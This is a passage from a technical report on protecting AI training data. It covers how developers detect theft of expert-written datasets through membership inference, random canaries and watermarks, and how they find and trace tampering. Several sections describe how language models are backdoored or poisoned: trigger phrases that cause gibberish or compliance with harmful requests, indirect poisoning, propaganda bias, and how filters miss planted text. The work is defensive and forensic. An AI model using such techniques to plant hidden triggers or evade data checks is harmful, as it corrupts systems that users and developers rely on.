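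Comparing every leaked example with millions of others in this way is slow. A technique called MinHash speeds this up by replacing each text with a short list of numbers. To get each number, a program hashes every word sequence in the text and keeps only the smallest hash. The chance that two texts have the same smallest hash equals their similarity. In the tenant example, any of the ten sequences is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the smallest hashes match only if that sequence is one of the four the texts share. The program repeats this with, say, 128 different hash functions, and the share of matches estimates the similarity with a typical error of about four percentage points. At four bytes per number, the lists for 50,000 examples take up about 26 megabytes. Many developers already use MinHash to remove near-duplicates from web text, so they only need to keep the lists.

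MinHash works badly on short excerpts. If a seller publishes 50 words of a 1,000-word example, all 46 of the excerpt's five-word sequences appear in the original, but they make up less than 5% of the original's sequences. For excerpts, the developer should measure the share of the excerpt's sequences that appear in its dataset, which here is 100%. It should also run the same comparison on similar data that it knows is not its own, to see how much overlap occurs by chance.

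Older versions of the dataset can help date the theft. If a sample contains a task that the developer added on 3 September and an error that it corrected on 20 September, the thief probably copied the data between those dates, or later from an outdated copy.

A match does not prove theft if both parties could have collected the same public text. A developer that finds 60% of a leaked web sample in its own collection has learned little if a public collection contains 55% of the same sample. The developer should look for features that the public source lacks. If a fault in its cleaning program cut some pages off mid-sentence and the leaked pages stop at the same words, the seller almost certainly has a copy of the developer's version. Planted records are just as useful, even if nobody has opened the links in them.

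Expert-written examples are usually better evidence, because they were never public, but they can also have a common source. Two contractors may have adapted the same textbook exercise or asked the same language model to write their answers. A supplier may also have sold the same tasks to another laboratory under a non-exclusive contract. The text would then match perfectly, and the leak could have come from the other customer. The developer can rule out a resale only if the supplier gave each buyer a marked copy or will disclose who else bought the tasks.

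## Testing whether another model was trained on the stolen data

A competitor that trains on stolen examples has no reason to publish them, so the developer may find no leaked copy to match and have only the competitor's finished model to examine. Suppose a competitor releases a model that does well on the kind of spreadsheet tasks in the invented set of 2,000. The competitor may have stolen the set or paid for similar tasks of its own.

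Statisticians begin with the innocent explanation, which they call the null hypothesis. Here it is that the rival trained its model without the stolen data. The developer measures something about the model and accuses the rival only if an innocent model would very rarely give such a result. The false positive rate states how rarely:

false positive rate = Pr(the test flags the model | the rival trained it without the data)

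The test's false positive rate has to be very low, because a developer may want to test many models. At 5%, a developer that tests 30 innocent models will make 1.5 false accusations on average. The developer also has to show how it worked out the rate, and researchers disagree about when that is possible.

### The loss on a single example

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on models they had trained through commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, and the fact that a person's record is included is itself private.

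The simplest version uses the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text x of n tokens is

loss(x) = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is 1.15. If training on the phrase raises the last probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.60.

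Training examples therefore tend to have a lower loss than other texts, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains, and the tester flags any text whose loss is below a chosen threshold. But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, like a standard clause that appears in thousands of contracts. Most later tests try to correct for this. One subtracts the loss of a second model, which should find the standard clause just as easy:

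score(x) = loss of the suspect model on x − loss of the reference model on x

Other tests divide the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size, compare that loss with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text, or look only at the least probable tokens, where memorised text should stand out most.

### Weak results on large models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) tested the plain loss and these four corrections on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's training collection, the Pile, is public, so they knew which texts were in it. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a test gives a random training example a more suspicious score than a random text from outside the collection. Random guessing gives 0.5. On a sample of the whole collection, the five tests scored between 0.511 and 0.558 against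 the largest model, which has 12 billion weights. Scores were above 0.6 only for computer code.

Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text can fail because developers usually go through a large collection about once, so the model memorises little of it. When Duan and colleagues tested models whose developers had repeated the data, the tests' AUC rose steadily with the number of repetitions. Overlap between texts also makes the tests less reliable. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in medical papers outside the training data also occurred somewhere in it, as did 77% of those in code. The tests are also easy to defeat. After the researchers changed a tiny share of the tokens in real training examples, the tests classified them as outside texts, often more confidently than they did real outside texts.

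It was possible that these tests were simply too crude. The strongest ones require training many reference models, some with the example in their data and some without. The tester then compares how well the suspect model's loss fits each group:

ratio = Pr(this loss | trained on x) / Pr(this loss | not trained on x)

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to find out how much this helps. With 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 whenever they trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. More passes made membership easier to detect. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after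 two passes through half as much data.

Few developers would train 128 models to check one rival. Most would use tests that need less computing, and for those tests these figures are closer to an upper limit than a typical result. But the figures are for pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of mostly web text. A thief would probably use expert-written examples later, in fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and developers often repeat them. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports much better results at that stage. Its test checks whether the correct token still has an unusually high probability where the model's first guess is wrong. When wrongly flagging 1% of other examples, the test found 66.3% of the training examples, compared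 with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

These figures come from tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using texts from Wikipedia. Results on newer models are more modest. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) covers every stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model with a documented training process. It matched the training examples and the outside texts on three characteristics and removed any outside text that turned up in the training data. The best test reached an AUC of 0.68, which is still far too low to accuse anyone based on one example. Curated maths data was much easier to detect than any other kind, which is encouraging for owners of reinforcement-learning tasks and worked solutions.

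### Pooling many examples

A developer that suspects theft usually has thousands of examples to test. Dataset inference combines the scores of many of these examples and compares the result with the scores of similar examples that the rival cannot have used. If a weak test has an AUC of 0.55 with 100 examples in each group, a result that high would occur by chance about 11% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, it would occur less than once in 10,000 times. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester pools documents in this way.

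Pooling also magnifies differences that have nothing to do with training. If the comparison examples are slightly harder to predict than the suspected ones, testing 1,000 of each will produce strong evidence that a model was trained on the suspected examples even if it wasn't. This has already misled researchers. Many early studies used texts published after a model's training data ended as their comparison examples. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that these later texts were easy to tell apart from the earlier ones without using the model, for instance because they mentioned later events. Duan and colleagues suspect that the same flaw explains the high success rates in earlier work.

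Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) go further in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, arguing that even a well-matched comparison can't prove training. The false positive rate is how often the test would flag a model that the rival might have produced without the data. The developer can't measure this by testing the rival's one actual model on many texts. In the paper's extreme example, half of all innocent training runs give a loss of 0 on the developer's text and half give a loss of 1, while all of them give a loss of 1 on the comparison texts. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags a comparison text, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, yet it would wrongly accuse half of all innocent rivals. Finding the true rate would require retraining the rival's model many times without the disputed data. Nobody outside the company knows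 what else was in the training data, and the retraining would be prohibitively expensive anyway.

Unpublished drafts don't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model trained without the books would still find "Harry Potter" much more likely than "Leo Osborne" because of reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles, so its low loss on the novel would not be evidence that it was trained on the novel.

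This last objection is weaker for stolen data, since a model can't learn about a confidential spreadsheet task from fan pages. The point about having only one model still applies in full. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) illustrate the risk in *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models*. They test models that learn by filling in hidden parts of images or texts. Their method needs the model's numerical description of each input and a private dataset for comparison. They draw 30 random samples from each dataset and conclude that the data "has been stolen" if the resulting probability is below 0.05. But all 30 samples go through the same model, so the figure does not show how often an innocent model would fail. A developer can reasonably use loss tests and dataset inference to decide which rivals to examine more closely, but needs stronger evidence to accuse one of theft.

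### Randomly chosen canary records

Zhang and colleagues describe a test whose false positive rate anyone can calculate. It uses canary records, which are planted training examples unique to the dataset, and their content must be chosen at random.

Suppose the developer selects 20 of the spreadsheet tasks. For each one, a program makes up 100 invoice numbers in the same format and picks one at random to put in the task. The other 99 are never used anywhere. When a suspicious model appears, the developer gives it the text of each task up to the invoice number, calculates the model's loss on each of the 100 candidates, and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

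An innocent rival's model can't depend on which number the program picked. The model may have strong preferences among the 100 candidates for all sorts of reasons, but only ten of them can be in the top ten places. The chance that the planted number is one of those ten is therefore at most 10%. In general,

false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of candidates and k is the lowest rank that counts as a hit. Nobody has to retrain the rival's model or know what else was in its training data. The formula also holds for the odd model in the example above, because the chance comes from the developer's random choice and not from the rival's training.

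A model that wasn't trained on the stolen data would rank about two of the 20 planted numbers in the top tenth. The table shows how often it would rank more of them there by chance.

| Planted strings in the top tenth, out of 20 | Chance that an innocent model does at least this well |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4.3% |
| 6 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.24% |
| 8 | 0.04% |

The probability of eight landing in the top tenth by chance is about 0.0004. Even if a developer tests 30 models that were not trained on the stolen data, the chance that any of them produces this result is only about 1.2%.

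A score below eight hits does not rule out that the rival model was trained on the stolen tasks. If that training gives each planted number a 40% chance of reaching the top tenth, a model trained on the tasks would still score fewer than eight hits about 42% of the time. Planting more numbers makes the test more sensitive without making false accusations more likely.

The test is valid only if the developer can prove that it made the random choice before the rival trained its model. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could use the finished model to rank the 100 invoice numbers in each group, then claim to have planted the top one. Any model would then appear to have been trained on the stolen data in all 20 groups. The developer should record the planted strings, the unused ones and the method of choosing them before anyone else gets the dataset. It can give a hash of that list to a notary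 or another outsider to establish the date without revealing the strings. The list should also include some secret random text, or someone who knew the format could guess the strings and check the guesses against the hash.

The developer also needs to record its test plan before running the test. If it can choose afterwards among the top 1, 5, 10 or 20 places, and among several ways of prompting the model, it has many chances to find a result that looks incriminating.

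Zhang and colleagues also require that the canary not influence anything else the rival might collect. An invented invoice number meets this requirement, but an amusing invented company name might not if contractors repeat it in public.

### Randomness that is already in the data

A developer that planted no canaries before the theft may still be able to test a model for the stolen data. Datasets of code or web pages contain many strings that a computer generated at random or nearly so, such as file hashes, shortened web addresses and digital-currency wallet addresses. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) use these strings as canaries in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*. For each one, they generate 127 new strings of the same type and check whether the model ranks the original unusually high among them.

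Tests on the Pythia models and an earlier OLMo model used 100 strings each. When the data was in the training collection, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most 0.0031. In the seven tests where it was not, the probability was between 0.066 and 0.96, so none led to a false accusation at the threshold of 0.01. Seven tests are too few to confirm a false accusation rate of 1%. The stronger argument for the method is that the strings are random.

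That argument fails if the new strings differ from the originals in any way. Rossi and colleagues found that using capitals where the originals had lowercase letters made the test flag models that had never trained on the data. Some hashes also appear in many places, because a popular file has the same hash wherever it is published, and a rival's model might have learned the hash from any of those places. A developer should use only strings that occur nowhere outside its own data.

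Rossi and colleagues also tried a maths dataset, GSM8K, which has no such strings. They treated each word problem as a template and changed its numbers consistently, so that a girl who sold 48 hair clips in one version sold a different number in another. After they had trained a small model on 100 problems, the test gave a probability of 0.0000016. It also worked with 50 problems, giving 0.0008. The approach suits expert-written tasks, but experts don't choose numbers at random. Someone who wants the answer to be half of the first number will pick an even one, and most people prefer round numbers. A model may therefore favour the original numbers even if it wasn't trained on them. The developer can avoid this by having a program choose the numbers when the expert writes the task, and recording them.

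Random selection can also make dataset inference sound. Suppose the developer picks 200 of its 2,000 tasks at random before anyone else receives the set, and stores them separately for use as a test set. The two groups then differ in style and difficulty only by chance. If a rival's model later does better on the 1,800 shared tasks than on the 200 held back, the developer can reshuffle the groups thousands of times to estimate how often chance would produce a gap that large. Even an AUC of 0.55 would occur by chance only 1% of the time. This works only if the data was stolen from a place that never held the 200 tasks. A thief who took everything from the supplier that wrote them would have both groups, and the test would find no difference.

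### Other ways to mark a dataset

Developers can also add material to their dataset to try to change how a model behaves if somebody trains it on that data. These methods differ in what they add and in how much access they need to the suspect model.

| Method | What the developer adds | What it needs from the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Random canaries, including copyright traps | Short random strings or passages | Probabilities for strings the developer supplies |
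| Radioactive data | Slight changes to images, or a hidden pattern in word choice | Weights or predictions for images; for word choice, only text |
| Backdoor watermark | Examples that connect a trigger to a particular answer | Only its answers |
| Indirect poisoning (*Winter Soldier*) | Passages of gibberish that a program has optimised | Its likeliest next tokens |

Copyright traps are canaries that authors add to their own documents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original proposal did not include ranking the traps against unused alternatives, which left no way to calculate the false positive rate. Authors can add this ranking if they choose their traps at random and record the choice beforehand.

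Radioactive data began with images. The owner shifts each picture's features too slightly for people to notice, and a statistical test can detect the shift in a model trained on the pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that later tests found the method less reliable for small datasets when the tester examined the model's weights. For text, the owner has a language model write or rewrite the examples. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red lists of tokens (words or parts of words), and the program slightly favours green tokens. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green tokens where 9 would be normal. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 in 100 trillion.

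The program that wrote that passage was favouring green words. A rival's model trained on such text would show a much weaker preference. If it used 27% green tokens instead of 25%, the developer would need about 7,500 tokens of its output to get a clear result. That much output is cheap to collect, and the developer doesn't need the model's token probabilities. But a program has to rewrite the dataset first, which may spoil the expert work the developer paid for.

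With a backdoor watermark, the owner adds examples in which a trigger, such as a rare phrase, always comes with the same answer. The owner later sends the phrase to the suspect model and compares its answers with those of a model that was not trained on the examples. This needs less access to the suspect model than any other method, but it puts a defect in the owner's own product. Li and colleagues warn that attackers could use the hidden trigger to manipulate the model, and that some versions rely on wrong labels, which lower the quality of the data. *HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) is designed to avoid both problems for image models. It selects a few pictures that are already difficult to classify and alters them very slightly to make them harder. A model trained on those pictures does noticeably better on them than one that was not.

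*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) hides the evidence more thoroughly. The dataset's owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret answer, both made of random tokens, and puts neither in the dataset. Instead, the owner adds passages that a program has found to push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would. If a rival trains a model on enough of these passages, it tends to respond to the secret prompt with the secret answer.

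To test a model, the developer sends it the secret prompt and looks at the 20 most likely next tokens, which some companies, including OpenAI, show to customers. The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens, so a random token has a 1 in 2,457 chance of being among the 20. A model that wasn't trained on the data has about a one in a million chance of showing two out of four one-token secrets. The strongest result, with four secrets of five tokens each and a model of 1.4 billion weights, had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ of arising by chance. Ordinary canaries reached 10⁻¹⁵ in the same experiment. The difference hardly matters in practice, because at either probability a clerical error or a forged record is a far more likely explanation than chance.

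The developer needs to know which tokens the rival's model uses, because Bouaziz and colleagues did not show that the passages work with a different vocabulary. The developer also needs its own language model to create the passages. Those made with a larger model worked better, even against smaller models.

### What a thief can do to the marks

A thief rarely uses a stolen dataset unchanged. Most developers routinely remove duplicates, which weakens any method that depends on repetition. Bouaziz and colleagues repeated their passages to reach the share they wanted, and canaries are also easier to detect after several appearances. The developer who owns the data can put the same invoice number in ten different tasks. A program that compares whole texts will keep all ten because the tasks differ. For the rank test, the ten tasks then count as one random choice.

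Quality filters are a bigger problem for *Winter Soldier*. In the paper's own test, an ordinary filter for low-quality text caught all of its passages. A human reader would also notice the passages at once in a set of expert-written tasks.

Paraphrasing all the data with a language model destroys a pattern in word choice and probably any trigger phrase. It also weakens loss tests, since changing a few tokens was enough to defeat them. As with recipient marks, random numbers that a task's reference solution depends on have the best chance of surviving. A thief who suspects this can change the numbers and recalculate the solutions, as Rossi and colleagues did with the maths problems, but this takes work and may introduce errors.

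The marked data may also be a tiny share of the rival's training data. Bouaziz and colleagues still got a signal when their passages made up 0.001% of all tokens, which is 150 million tokens in a training run of 15 trillion. A set of 50,000 expert examples of eight kilobytes each has about 100 million tokens, so the passages would need more tokens than the examples to reach that share. The word-choice pattern needs an even larger share, and the lowest that Zhang and colleagues mention is 5% of the training text.

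These shares are realistic only if the rival uses the stolen data for fine-tuning, where 100 million tokens may be a large part of the mix. Fine-tuning also comes last, and Hayes and colleagues found that examples from late in training tend to be easier to detect. But Bouaziz and colleagues tested their method only in pre-training, on at most 20 billion tokens, and left its behaviour after fine-tuning to future work, so developers can't yet rely on it to protect expert examples.

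Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could make a rival's model score suspiciously well on a loss test or on the comparison with the 200 withheld tasks. If the developer's own chatbot learned from the spreadsheet tasks, its answers could pass on some of their content to a rival's model trained on those answers. Distillation may break the developer's terms of use, but it isn't theft of the dataset.

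Canaries can help tell whether a model was trained on the stolen data or on the chatbot's answers if the developer puts a different random invoice number in the copy it uses for its own training. A model that learned from the chatbot could only have picked up that number, so a preference for the number in a supplier's copy suggests that the model was trained on the supplier's copy. Detection is harder if a thief trains one model on the stolen data and then uses its answers to train the model it sells, because those answers would probably never contain the invoice numbers. A pattern in word choice might survive this better, because it affects every sentence the first model writes, but the experiments above do not test this.

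If the suspect model returns only text, without probabilities, the developer can still give it the beginning of a canary record and see whether it completes the rest. Zhang and colleagues accept a correct completion as sound evidence if the missing part is long or unpredictable enough and the tester doesn't try too many prompts. If the missing part is a random nine-digit number and the developer makes 100 attempts, a model that wasn't trained on the record has at most about a one in ten million chance of producing it. Failure to complete the record is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect an example through its loss and how easily they could get the model to repeat it.

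A successful test shows that the rival's model was trained on the canary records, but not how the rival got them. The rival may have bought the tasks from a supplier that had no right to sell them, or collected them from a public website after a thief posted them there. If each recipient's copy has its own numbers, the developer can tell whose copy leaked, but it will need other evidence to argue that the rival knew the data was stolen.

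## Finding, tracing and repairing tampered data

An intruder who copied the spreadsheet tasks may also have changed some of them. A developer that investigates only the copying could then train its own model on the altered version. Permission to read data often comes with permission to change it. Microsoft's published link, some of Scale AI's shared documents and 237 of the keys that Truffle Security found let outsiders make changes. An account that cleans data or saves training logs needs write access, so a thief who steals its key gets that access too. Investigators should therefore list what each stolen credential allowed its holder to change, and check for changes even if the intruder seems to have wanted only a copy.

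### What an intruder can change

| Change | Example | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Documents that pair a trigger phrase with a particular response | Normal behaviour until the phrase appears |
| Altered answers | A wrong reference solution in a spreadsheet task | Learns the wrong method |
| Reversed ratings | The worse of two replies marked as the better one | Prefers replies that people disliked |
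| Altered grader | A grader that accepts an empty table | Earns scores without doing the work |
| Deleted examples | No more refusals of questions about weapons | Refuses less often |
| Altered records about the data | A false source or date for a web page | Filters keep pages they should drop, and tracing leads to the wrong source |

The first row describes a backdoor, a mechanism that dataset owners also use for watermarks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes attacks that change an example's label from attacks that change the example and leave its label correct. A reviewer who only checks whether the labels are right will miss the second kind. Deletions are also easy to miss, because a search for suspicious content can't find deleted examples.

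### How few documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

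They measured the result by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's text. At four bytes per token, that is 1.7 megabytes, which an intruder could add in a fraction of a second without triggering an alarm for unusual volume.

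Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and were just as vulnerable. This weakens the suggestion by the NSA and its partners to add more clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them.

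The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply if a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked. This result matters more for expert-written data, where an intruder could realistically alter a few hundred examples.

However, the researchers tested only simple behaviours, namely gibberish, compliance with harmful requests and a switch from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether a more complicated behaviour, such as sabotage by an AI agent, takes more documents. The figure of 250 therefore does not mean that 200 altered documents are harmless or that 300 are enough for every purpose.

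In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model rated a sentence praising the favoured company as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, did so 52.5% of the time without planted text and 71.5% of the time when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens. After instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, the figures were 51.3% and 54.0%. That remaining gap is less than two of the 60 test comparisons, so it may be chance. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

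A developer can't rely on later training to remove every kind of tampering. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work in which backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion weights. They also cite a study by Hubinger and others in which larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during pre-training, and a trained response to a trigger may last longer than a mild preference for one company, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

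An intruder may instead want to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning raises perplexity on clean text, compared with a model that had the same training without the poison. Their results roughly follow

quality loss = C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the results. They prove that if the loss depended smoothly on ε, a would generally be 2, so a hundredth of the poison would do a ten-thousandth of the damage. Their language models gave exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. In a simplified statistical model that they could solve exactly, the exponent is below 1 when the amount of data grows in step with the model. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredth of the poison still does a tenth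 of the damage. The simplified model is not a language model, but the result is a reason not to dismiss a small altered share as harmless. Unlike a backdoor, this damage shows up in ordinary quality tests.

### Changes before and after the first hash

If an intruder alters a file after the owner has signed the manifest, the file's hash no longer matches the one recorded there. The developer has to check the copy that the training run reads, because an intruder may have altered only the files on the cluster and left the master copy alone. The loading program should check each shard as it opens it, since files could be altered after an earlier check. An intruder with an employee's account and signing key can produce a new manifest that matches altered files, so investigators should also compare the signed versions with each other and ask the people who signed them whether they made the changes.

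A manifest does not help if someone changed the data before it was hashed. If an intruder at the supplier alters 30 spreadsheet tasks before delivery, the developer will sign the altered tasks, and they will pass every later check. To find the change, investigators need records from before the delivery, such as the supplier's drafts or the edit history in the labelling tool. The supplier can reduce this risk by signing each task when the expert submits it, but that would not reveal an expert who deliberately wrote a wrong answer. Souly and colleagues point out that hostile people could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though researchers know less about how practical this is than about how practical it is to tamper with web pages.

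Web data can change between being listed and being downloaded, for instance when an attacker buys an expired domain on the list. Graf and colleagues credit Carlini and others, whose *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* first appeared in 2023, with demonstrating this attack. The NSA and its partners estimate that it could cost as little as $60 for one well-known list of images. Comparing a file's hash at listing and at download exposes the switch, but rejecting every mismatch also discards images that their owners have only resized.

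Sites that anyone can edit have a related problem. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month on a known schedule, so a false edit made just before a page is copied may be included even if volunteers soon correct the live page. Carlini's team estimated that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, which Souly and colleagues calculate would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection. To reduce the risk, the site can copy its pages in random order or hold back new edits until someone has reviewed them. The NSA and its partners admit that both measures depend on reviewers recognising malicious edits, and that some edits look fine to people but still affect a model.

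Ordinary web pages have neither a reviewer nor a trusted first version, so the NSA and its partners recommend relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Counting websites may not be enough, however, because outsiders can add text to many unrelated sites through comment sections. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. A developer should therefore count only what the sites' owners published. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training or filtering them separately, and flagging pages that accept posts without a login. They also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. They did not test how well these measures work.

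### What each check misses

When a shard fails its hash check, the investigator can compare it with an older copy and list the examples that differ. Most differences will have innocent causes, such as a researcher who reran a cleaning program and forgot to sign the result. The investigator should look for changes that no such program would make, such as 40 altered answers that all concern one company. This comparison provides the best evidence available, but it requires an older copy that nobody has tampered with.

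Without one, the developer can filter for unusual examples, which the NSA and its partners recommend doing before every training run. Graf and colleagues planted comments in pages and tested them against an openly published set of filters for language, length, repetition and quality. After text extraction, 5.5% of these pages passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds but did not distinguish the planted text from normal comments.

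Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed the planted gibberish and the repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims written in natural language survived. Neither method helps if an attacker changes the data afterward. Shan and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat a filter by breaking into the server between filtering and training.

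Filters also produce too many false alarms to prove tampering. If the 260 billion tokens in the largest Souly experiment came in documents of 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would flag 260,000 clean documents and at most 250 planted ones. The developer could delete everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of its text, but would not know whether anyone had tampered with the data.

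Reading a random sample by hand works for small datasets. If an intruder altered 250 of 50,000 expert-written examples, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At three minutes per example, this takes 30 hours. But if a reviewer recognises only one altered example in ten, the chance of finding any falls to 26%. For the web collection, a sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of including a planted one. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on examples that the stolen credentials could have reached.

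The developer can also test the finished model, but ordinary tests will miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until it encounters the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models, and Bouaziz and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in test scores after planting their secret prompts. Souly and colleagues' models also behaved normally when given a phrase that looked similar to the trigger, so a tester who guesses almost the right phrase would not find the backdoor.

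The NSA and its partners suggest that a slow decline in a model's performance probably reflects a gradual change in the data it receives, and that an abrupt decline is more likely to result from an attack. This helps developers notice general damage, but the performance of a model with a backdoor may never decline.

Comparing models from before and after the suspected change is more promising. The developer can ask both the same few thousand questions about sensitive subjects, with names swapped as in Graf's experiment, and look for shifts in the answers that the new training data should not have caused. This can reveal a new bias towards a company or politician, but it still can't reveal a response to a phrase that nobody tried.

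### From a bad output back to its source

Sometimes the first sign of tampering is a complaint that the model did something strange. If the developer can find the training examples that caused the behavior, it can use its provenance records (the log of where each example came from and who changed it) to trace those examples to a supplier, an account or a machine.

A text search is the obvious first step, and it will find a planted document that contains the trigger and the bad response. It fails against the indirect method that Bouaziz and colleagues developed, in which the training data contains neither the secret prompt nor the secret answer.

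Shan and colleagues built a tool that works back from a single bad output. It needs the input that caused it, the model and all of the model's training data, and it proceeds as follows:

1. For each training example, the tool estimates how the model's final layer would change if the model had not learned from that example.
2. It divides the examples into two groups according to these estimates, so that examples with similar effects end up together.
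3. It makes a copy of the model forget one group, by training the copy to give no particular answer on that group while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. It tests the copy on the input that caused the bad output. If the bad answer has become no less likely, the group is probably innocent and the tool sets it aside.
5. It divides the remaining examples again and stops when it can't remove any more.

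The test in step 4 is

loss of the original model on the bad answer ≥ loss of the copy on the bad answer

A backdoor should get weaker when the model forgets the poisoned examples, but not when it forgets clean ones. The examples must be handled in groups because each poisoned example contributes very little. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate the effect of each example separately. In the same paper, they correctly identified less than 69% of the poisoned examples in a small image collection, and on a collection of 1.3 million images they had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

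The grouping tool took between two minutes and three and a half hours to run. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned ones. Even this low error rate can put innocent people under suspicion. In a test with 1.3 million images, 10% of them poisoned, the results imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 1,150 images. Investigators should look for a concentration of flagged examples and not accuse anyone over a single one. If a contractor wrote 2% of the tasks but 27 of the 30 flagged ones, the contractor's account deserves attention, although an intruder may have been using it.

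The experiments covered image recognition and malware detection, with up to 2.6 million examples. Shan and colleagues did not try the tool on language models, where the poison may be 250 documents among hundreds of millions. Step 1 alone would require running the whole training collection through the model again, which would take a substantial part of the computation used in the original training. The approach is more practical for fine-tuning data. It might also find indirect poison, since it groups examples by their effect on the weights rather than by their wording, but neither team has tried this.

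*Delta-Influence* (2024) returns to influence functions, using them to make models unlearn poisoned data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks to malicious participants rather than malicious examples. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, so nobody has the full dataset to search. A similar method could help when a supplier refuses to hand over its data.

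The Souly result also suggests an approach for language models that needs less computing. If a small model picks up a backdoor from the same number of documents as a large one, investigators can train several small models, each without one suspected supplier's data, and see which one does not react to the trigger. Training a model with 600 million weights on 12 billion tokens takes about 1/470 of the computing needed to train one with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens. However, investigators must already know the trigger, and a small model may be unable to learn a complicated behaviour.

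### Restoring the data and the models

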